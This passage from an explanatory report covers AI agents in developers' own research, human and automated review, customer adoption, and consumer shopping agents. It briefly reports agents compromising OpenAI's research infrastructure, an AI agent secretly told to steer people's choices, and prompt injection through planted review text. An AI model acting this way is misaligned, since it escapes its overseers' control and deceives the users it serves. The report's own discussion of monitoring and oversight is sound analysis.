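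The test used only bugs that had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so it shows that Claude catches some mistakes that people miss. It doesn't measure how many mistakes Claude would miss that people catch, which Anthropic would need to know before replacing human reviewers. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the agents whose work it checks.

Both companies rely mainly on automated monitors to detect misbehaviour. People review only a small share of agents' activity and could not realistically read it all. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A low share of human review isn't necessarily careless, since a bank's fraud team doesn't look at every payment either. The important question is how often serious problems get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

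Outsiders have little evidence on that question. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research report that Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' alerts. They propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many go unnoticed. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays.

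### Deciding what to do next

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At this level, agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where agents do large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research Anthropic measured.

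Anthropic's definition of leading a task, which underlies the 26% figure, leaves the request and the approval with people. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the figure as a sign that companies are increasingly handing agents high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy, but in their fuller account they agree that people still make those decisions. They also point out that an average can hide extremes. Agents might lead every task in one line of research even though people direct most of the work elsewhere.

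OpenAI's data also suggest that people still choose the direction of the research. The company sorted its agents' text by type of research activity, and very little of it was high-level planning. This measure may understate agents' influence, though, because an agent can recommend an experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to run it.

Anthropic tested how far a group of Claude agents could get by themselves on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had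 chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested models on smaller decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%. Both would probably win less often on ordinary decisions, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor one, so the improvement between the two models is more informative than either percentage.

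OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions. Even if people keep the final say over such a system, their approval might be a weak check on it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secretly been told to favour it.

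### How much faster research has become

METR tried to measure the speed of Anthropic's progress directly, because using more agents does not necessarily make research faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

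The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

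Outsiders can't check all the data behind the estimate because Anthropic redacted some of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, but the unreleased models rule that out.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

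Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Models improve through better methods and more computing for training. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times faster. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is that labour has become ten times faster.

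Cotra's tenfold speed-up means each researcher works as if they had ten days for every ordinary day, which is not the same as having ten assistants. OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays therefore can't be compared directly with it. The required speed-up is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times. In the spring, Anthropic estimated it at roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing.

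Staff surveys are inconclusive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. By November, staff were informally reporting a twelvefold speed-up from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. But in a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about risk.

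Timing people's work has problems too. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. A year later, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before but could no longer reliably time the work of those who ran several agents at once.

### The developer as its own customer

A developer is the supplier, buyer and approver of the agents it uses, so no outside customer can refuse them or attach conditions. Unlike a bank that buys agents, it doesn't have to send confidential data to another company or negotiate a contract, and its researchers can ask the people who built the model how it works. The researchers also get access before anyone else, because the company has to run a model to finish and test it. Some models never go on sale.

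Developers don't pay list price for their own usage. If serving a dollar's worth of usage costs OpenAI about 15 cents, as it appears to cost Anthropic, the median researcher's $600 of daily usage would cost the company about $90. But when computing is scarce, running an agent in-house may mean turning away a customer who would have paid full price, so the true cost can be much higher.

The same company that wants its research to go faster also decides how much checking its agents need. Both companies have safety policies that can restrict a model's use, but they write and apply these policies themselves. Outsiders may disagree with the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's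 early-warning threshold for automated research.

Selling to cautious customers may even encourage internal use, because it gives a developer a reason to show them how much its own staff rely on agents. In a September essay aimed at businesses, OpenAI's finance chief cited the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what agents make possible.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of a human check

A rule from computer engineering helps to explain why developers may remove people from the research process even if those people work well. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job becomes faster:

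speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that agents take over, and s is how many times faster they do that share. Suppose a research project takes 100 days by hand and agents work 100 times faster than people. If agents take over 90% of the work, their part shrinks from 90 days to 0.9, but people still need 10 days for the rest. The project takes 10.9 days and the speed-up is about 9. If agents take over 99%, people need 1 day and agents need 0.99, so the project takes 1.99 days and the speed-up is about 50.

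Making the agents faster would help much less. If they worked 1,000 times faster than people but still did only 90% of the work, the project would take 10.09 days, nearly all of it human work, and the speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9.

By the same arithmetic, each human check slows the work proportionally more as automation spreads. The last column below shows the effect of adding a check that takes a person one day.

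| Share of work automated | Length of project | Speed-up | Extra time from a one-day check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 | 2% |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.99 days | 50 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1.1 days | 91 | 91% |

A human check that takes one day adds 1% to the length of a 100-day project but 50% to a two-day project. Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition will therefore push developers to hand over the remaining human steps, including decisions, to agents. A developer that kept the check would fall further behind rivals that dropped it.

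That argument includes the time a check takes but leaves out the time it might save. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a project contains a mistake that would waste 20 days. A one-day check that always caught the mistake would save two days on average, which is more time than it takes, at every level of automation. However, a developer deciding on speed alone would drop a check that mainly benefited the public.

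In the formula, p is the share of researchers' time that used to go to work agents now do, not the share of code that agents write. If coding once took half of researchers' time and agents took over 90% of the coding, p would be 45%. Even with agents 100 times faster than people, the speed-up would be only about 1.8.

Agents can also create new work for people. If someone needed five extra days to review the agents' output in the project with 90% automation, the project would take 15.9 days and the speed-up would fall from 9 to about 6. But research groups run many projects at once, so a researcher can work on one while agents work on another, which saves some of the waiting time in the formula. A developer can also hire more reviewers.

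A training experiment that takes a week on the available chips still takes a week if an agent starts it, unless the agent finds a more efficient way to run it. The formula can include that week as work that automation doesn't speed up, but it leaves out the competition between agents and experiments for the same chips.

### What slows internal use

Limits on computing power have not stopped the acceleration so far. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without more computing power rules out the strongest claims that these limits would hold research back, but that they could still do so later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

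OpenAI calls computing power a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. It ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not explain all of the increase.

Unreliable output is a more immediate limit. In OpenAI's research organisation, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers can't leave an agent unattended for a whole day if it is likely to need help partway through. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the results, so the rate may be too high if the judge missed some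 failures.

People also have to choose the problems and decide which results to believe. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Delegating work can weaken the understanding people need to judge well. One Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been working on.

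Developers can quickly restrict their own use of agents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, though some other research continued. OpenAI attributed these steps to security and safety and did not mention pressure from customers.

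A later restriction mostly moved research to other models. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing given to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that total computing for this work fell by only about 2%.

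Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when capabilities advance, or are expected to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models. It is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take over more research, but it has not said which decisions. By Amdahl's law, this requirement would slow Anthropic's research proportionally more as more of the work is automated.

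## How far customers lag behind developers in using agents

Customers use agents far less than developers do, even when both have the same product. Caution explains some of the difference, but most of it seems to have other causes.

### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues provide the closest comparison, with data on both OpenAI's workers and its customers. They divided the customers into organisational users, who have business accounts, and individual users, who have free or personal plans. They counted only people who had recently used ChatGPT or Codex, and software sorted the requests so that no researcher had to read them. Their main measure is the share of output tokens that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. The data run to 11 June 2026. At a forum that OpenAI (2026) held in July, Drew Johnston said that more than 95% of the company's workers had used Codex in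 the past month.

| June 2026 | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | over 95% |
| Share of output tokens from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran agents in parallel that week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" (a saved set of instructions) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

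Combined token shares make customers look closer to OpenAI than they are, because a few heavy users produce most of the tokens. The first two rows imply that the average organisational user who had adopted Codex produced about ten times as many tokens with it as the average organisational user produced with ChatGPT. Engineers at these customers got 88.3% of their combined tokens from Codex, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it. For legal staff, the combined share was 17.6% and the average was 1.9%. At OpenAI, the average engineer gets 99% of their tokens from Codex and the average lawyer gets more than 85%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

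Use inside OpenAI grew quickly in every department. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median worker's output from both products rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. These figures measure the amount of text produced, so they don't show how much useful work was done.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly Codex users among customers have grown 108-fold in legal and 5-fold in engineering since February. The legal figure doesn't necessarily mean that customers' lawyers are catching up with OpenAI's, because it counts people rather than text and starts from almost nobody. If a firm with 1,000 lawyers went from one Codex user to 108, the other 892 would still be working without it.

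Even in engineering, the work that suits agents best, customers were more than six months behind OpenAI. The average OpenAI engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, while the average engineer at a customer had moved only 26.8% six months later. The delay need not last, since the Codex share among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026.

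The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that all these numbers come from the company that sells the product. OpenAI's finance chief was among the people who reviewed the study. The study covers only OpenAI's products, so an engineer who programs with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question counts as someone who doesn't use agents, which exaggerates the gap. Treating ChatGPT as a plain chatbot also exaggerates it, because 21.9% of ChatGPT's responses used an outside tool such as web search. The data predate the July launch of ChatGPT Work.

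### What "uses AI" measures

Surveys of American businesses and workers seem to show an even wider gap. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses that use AI has reached 25.0% (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026 (Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Both figures measure AI use, which is a much weaker condition than delegating work to agents.

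The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Until October, its examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A restaurant that asked a chatbot to reword its menu would answer yes, as would OpenAI, so the question doesn't separate light use from heavy use. On 19 October, because of an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The new wording may have affected the latest answers.

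The survey also gives every business the same weight, regardless of size. About 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI by early October, compared with 21% to 23% of those with fewer than 20. Last winter, about a tenth of the businesses contacted answered more detailed questions about how they used AI. Drawing on those answers, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers used generative AI mostly for writing or editing (85%) and for finding information or technical help (50%).

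Even regular users may spend little time with AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports a survey in which 45.2% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May, but it took up only 6.3% of all working hours. That is about 14% of the users' working time.

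A small share of workers accounts for most of the time AI saves. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that the 9% who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Some of them may be delegating whole tasks, but none of these figures distinguishes asking a chatbot a quick question from giving an agent a day's work. Few small businesses use AI for coding, the most common job for agents. In *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, Scribner (2026) describes a survey of 2,474 owners, 15% of whom used AI to write or debug software.

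Subtracting Gallup's 16% from OpenAI's 95% therefore doesn't give the gap in agent use. Gallup's figure includes people who only chat with AI, which makes the gap look too small. But the gap also looks too large because Gallup's figure covers workers such as cooks and drivers, whose jobs give them little reason to use a coding agent.

### Why customers lag

Earlier access to models explains little of the Codex gap, because customers had Codex too. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what a model can do, since otherwise people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. Use does vary among customers with the same models. In June, the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January.

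Cheap computing power probably matters more. OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its workers use. Its median researcher uses $600 worth a day at list price, which would cost a customer about $150,000 over 250 working days, more than most employers would approve per employee. But a few trial runs cost little, so price explains the shortage of heavy users better than it explains why most organisational users hadn't used Codex in the past month. No study has isolated the effect of price.

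OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters provide the best evidence that skill and encouragement matter. Few of them are likely to be programmers, yet they switched to agents within weeks, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. At the July forum, Johnston attributed the switch to enthusiastic colleagues, encouragement from leaders and shared know-how. He thought agents had been able to do much of this work for some time before teams reorganised around them. The tools were also improving during those months, so training may not fully explain the switch.

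The kind of work also affects how much customers use agents. Engineers and lawyers at the same customer generally work under the same contract with OpenAI, so a company-wide reluctance to use agents can't explain why engineers use Codex so much more. OpenAI's explanation is that a codebase gives an agent clear context and that tests make its output easier to check. Lawyers may have particular reasons for caution, such as confidential documents. OpenAI's own lawyers handle those too, but they don't have to send them to another company.

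Agents also need connections to a company's files and software. Ken Claassen, who helps lead a sales team at OpenAI, described giving Codex full access to the team's customer records and call recordings, and writing 2,400 words of instructions for a single function. Plugins provide such connections, and 95% of active users at OpenAI use them each week, compared with 21% at the heaviest-using customers and 9% at typical ones. A bank might not have a plugin because nobody has set it up or because its security team refused it. Both cases count as non-use, so the figures don't distinguish the work of integration from caution.

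Liability and regulation don't seem to keep firms away from AI altogether. In early autumn, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used it, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large finance firms use AI, which puts them among the heaviest adopters.

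OpenAI's data on its business customers also indicate that a large part of the lag exists where regulation is light. Typical customers use similar numbers of tokens in every industry, and the gap between leading and typical firms is widest in information and technology (11.7 times), where few firms face the supervision a bank does. Individual users, who have no compliance department, adopt Codex least, although many of them have no work to give it.

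But regulated buyers may use as many tokens as other firms and still withhold permissions from agents. British financial firms, for example, keep agents away from payments. Neither token counts nor the Census survey would show these restrictions. Caution probably affects what customers let agents do more than whether they use AI.

Nearly half of workers who don't use AI object to it on ethical grounds or worry about data privacy and security, according to Gallup data in Jones (2026), *Why your employees aren't using AI*. A worker who thinks AI is unethical may avoid it even if the employer has approved it, so the figure doesn't measure enterprise caution.

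### Models that stay inside

Release delays add to the gap, because developers use their newest models before customers can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and describes weeks or months of internal testing and refinement as normal. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks apart. If it released every new model at that pace, after six weeks in-house, its staff would have a better model than customers half the time, and if the delay were 12 weeks or more, they would always have a better one.

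Developers may also permanently reserve a model for internal use, as Anthropic was planning in August 2026 to do with Model 2. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives much the same commercial reason for this as Stix and colleagues, that selling a model that speeds up AI research would help competitors.

Safety concerns are another reason customers lag behind developers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

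Caution about releasing a model can unintentionally shift its use toward the developer's own staff. Suppose a developer postpones a finished model's release from March to September because outsiders might misuse it. Its researchers then have the model to themselves for six more months, and they may also get some of the computing power that would have served customers. The effect would be weaker if the developer were worried about what the model itself might do, since it would have reason to restrict its own researchers too, as OpenAI did with Astra.

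A developer that withholds its most autonomous model is acting on its own caution, but buyers' caution could reinforce that decision. The developer gives up less revenue if banks would have refused to use the model anyway. Enterprise caution would then make internal-only use cheaper rather than constrain it. The effect is probably small while programmers and technology companies are eager to pay for such models.

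### Whether the two rates move together

If customers' caution held developers back, the growth of developers' own use of agents should tend to rise and fall with customers' willingness to use them. In the first half of 2026, use grew both inside and outside OpenAI, but heavy use grew faster inside. Johnston and colleagues found that, over the period they tracked, the daily running time of workers' agents at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% at OpenAI and by about 25% among organisational users.

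Customers are catching up with OpenAI in how many people use agents, although OpenAI's heaviest users are pulling further ahead in how much work they delegate. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of Codex users who weren't developers rose 189-fold among organisational users and 12-fold at OpenAI, where far fewer people had yet to start using it.

The order in which OpenAI and its customers adopted agents is more informative than either growth rate. OpenAI's engineers adopted them well before most of its customers' engineers did, and its lawyers followed while hardly any lawyers elsewhere were using Codex. OpenAI evidently didn't need its customers to adopt agents first, which counts against the idea that customers' habits directly limit a developer's own. But the order doesn't help much in judging the slower effect of lost revenue.

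Even if customers' and developers' use of agents had grown in parallel, that would not have proved that customers' caution constrains developers, since better models encourage both to delegate more. A stronger test needs a change in customers' caution unrelated to model quality. The data retention dispute came close to providing one. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 that summer, yet Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily in-house in August. There are no weekly figures to show whether that use would have grown faster without the dispute, and the effects of a 12-week refusal are a poor guide to those of one lasting years.

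## Consumer agents for browsing, shopping and computer use

People who use agents at home don't need approval from a procurement or compliance department. If they were willing to let agents spend their money and manage their accounts, developers could profit from autonomous agents without meeting the requirements of cautious enterprise customers such as banks. By late 2026 millions of people had tried such an agent, but shops, payment systems and the agents' own settings still limited what it could do.

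### How an agent operates a browser

A consumer agent works in the same loop as a coding agent, but it clicks and types on web pages instead of editing files, and checks each new page to see whether its last action worked. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways of presenting a page to the model. The software can turn the page into text and number every button and field, so the model can reply with a command such as "click 1582". The software can also send a picture of the page, and the model works out the coordinates to click. Some agents combine the two methods.

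An agent's browser can run on the user's computer or on the developer's. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, gives each user a separate virtual machine, or simulated computer, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). Those machines presumably run on Meta's servers.

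Agents also differ in when they stop for user approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet worked on its own once a user had started it.

### Where a purchase can stop

To have Muse buy a coffee machine from Walmart for no more than $200, a user must first sign in to Walmart through the Muse app. Muse then passes the request to Agent Gateway, Walmart's system for outside agents, which returns matching products and helps fill a basket. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*, reports that shoppers can set spending limits, require approval before each purchase and review the agent's orders. Walmart doesn't give Muse their shopping history.

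Meta can stop the purchase by having Muse refuse the request, and Walmart can stop it by closing the gateway or rejecting the order. If the user has required approval, the purchase doesn't go ahead until they have seen the basket and agreed. The bank that issued the card then checks the payment and can decline it. In Britain and the European Union, the bank often has to ask the customer to confirm an online payment, for example in its app.

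The $200 limit is most reliable if Walmart's system or the bank enforces it, because a limit mentioned only in the chat depends on the model remembering it.

### How many people use them

Chatbot users greatly outnumber agent users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and it peaked at about 4 million paying weekly users, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*. That was 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time but only 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users. OpenAI had been aiming for 10% of weekly users. Within months the number fell below 1 million. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

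A person familiar with ChatGPT Agent told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that problems with speed, reliability and security also hurt usage, and that OpenAI turned to specialised agents, such as one for researching products.

OpenAI also redesigned Instant Checkout, which had let people pay for goods inside ChatGPT. By March 2026 it was moving payment to checkouts that run through plugins. Search Engine Land reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't complete purchases there. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools at the time.

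In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (December 2025), Yang and colleagues analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's products. Productivity and learning accounted for 57% of requests to the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, and 55% of requests were for personal use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) summarises the study as showing that use is concentrated in knowledge-intensive occupations.

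Muse then grew much faster than ChatGPT Agent had. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. According to *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026), people had downloaded Muse more than 20 million times by the end of November. OpenAI launched a competitor, Dots, in late September.

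| Product | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion, autumn 2026 | weekly users, mostly of the chatbot |
| Codex, probably with ChatGPT Work | about 20 million, August 2026 | weekly users, including at work |
| ChatGPT Agent | under 1 million, late 2025 | paying weekly users |
| Muse | over 10 million, October 2026 | accounts |
| Muse | over 20 million, November 2026 | downloads |

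Accounts and downloads include people who tried Muse once and gave up, so they can't be compared directly with weekly users. Orders are better evidence of use. The fraud-prevention firm Forter found that Muse placed 51% of the orders made by AI agents at its client shops between 18 and 24 November (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week*). Grok placed 22%, ChatGPT 18%, the startup Instinct 4%, ChatGPT Agent 3% and Google 2%. That leaves almost none for Comet or Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, although Forter may have mistaken some agents for people.

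HUMAN Security, another firm that monitors shopping sites, attributed about 70% of agents' retail activity to Muse during the peak of the sales (Prior, 2026, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). The higher figure is compatible with Forter's because an agent can visit many pages without buying anything. Orders by agents were at 115 times the previous year's level, but the consultancy Bain estimates that agents still account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites.

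### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Amazon has gone furthest in trying to keep outside agents away. According to its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity had also declined to label its agent's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

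Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won an order in March 2026 that would have banned Comet's agent from customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court overturned the order on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" a website under American computer crime law. The court held that the user does, using the agent as a tool, because Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. It also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

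The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon can still set terms for its own site. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling may also protect Muse less well than Comet. The court found that Perplexity's own computers were not connecting to Amazon, but Meta's are if Muse's virtual machines run on Meta's servers.

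Amazon blocks Meta's shopping agent, Muse, saying that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage but can't see them. Amazon also has a commercial reason for the block, since an agent can skip the advertisements that bring Amazon $68.6 billion a year. On 25 November, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the companies were negotiating and that search results and advertising were major issues. An agreement on those points could end the block without making Muse safer or less autonomous.

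eBay also refuses outside agents, but Walmart opened its gateway in October, and the grocery service Instacart has made its own agreement with Meta. Muse launched in Britain in late November with eight retail partners, and users must authorise purchases, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, expects that smaller sellers will have to let agents in. A few large retailers will therefore probably have most of the bargaining power over what agents may do.

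### Payment networks, consumer law and app stores

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that give an agent a payment token, which replaces the card number and can be restricted or canceled by the network. The token lets a bank distinguish the agent's purchases from the customer's own and limit what the agent can spend. But if an agent enters an ordinary card number at checkout, the purchase may look to the bank like the cardholder's own.

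Consumer law mostly decides who pays after a mistake. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but someone who told an agent to shop may struggle to argue that a bad purchase was unauthorised. British and European shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days, which makes many of an agent's mistakes reversible. That right doesn't cover most flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, so an agent's mistakes can be harder to undo when it books a holiday.

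Apple and Google can remove an agent from their app stores, and both have their own assistants to promote. So far Apple's store has helped Meta's Muse, which overtook ChatGPT as the store's top free app in September, according to *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity* (Herrera, 2026). Removing Muse would hurt Meta but wouldn't end the product, because British users can also reach it through its website and WhatsApp.

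### Failed tasks and hostile pages

Browser agents often complete part of a long task without finishing it. In *CAP* (2026), an August test of agents on tasks that span several websites, Comet had the highest partial-completion score, 48%, but finished only 6% of tasks. It did worse on steps that depended on interpreting a page correctly than on complicated actions. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), agents had to find information and turn it into documents or slides. Comet, running Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 12% of the document tasks and 2.7% of all tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

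Ordinary purchases are easier than these tests, and agents had already scored far higher on simpler tests. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 result of 89.1% on a set of web tasks. But an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes would complete a 20-step task correctly only about 67% of the time. Forter's data cover only completed orders, so they don't show how often Muse gives up or buys the wrong thing.

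Malicious text on a web page can also redirect an agent, an attack called prompt injection. The model reads the user's request and the page's contents together, and it may mistake text on the page for an instruction. For instance, someone could plant instructions in a product review to steer an agent towards a different seller. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but the *2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented safety evaluation for Comet.

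Storing passwords where the model can't see them prevents an attacker from tricking it into revealing them, but a misdirected agent can still use them to log in and buy something. Approval before payment helps if the user sees the true seller, price and address and reads them carefully.

### Whether consumer demand makes up for businesses' caution

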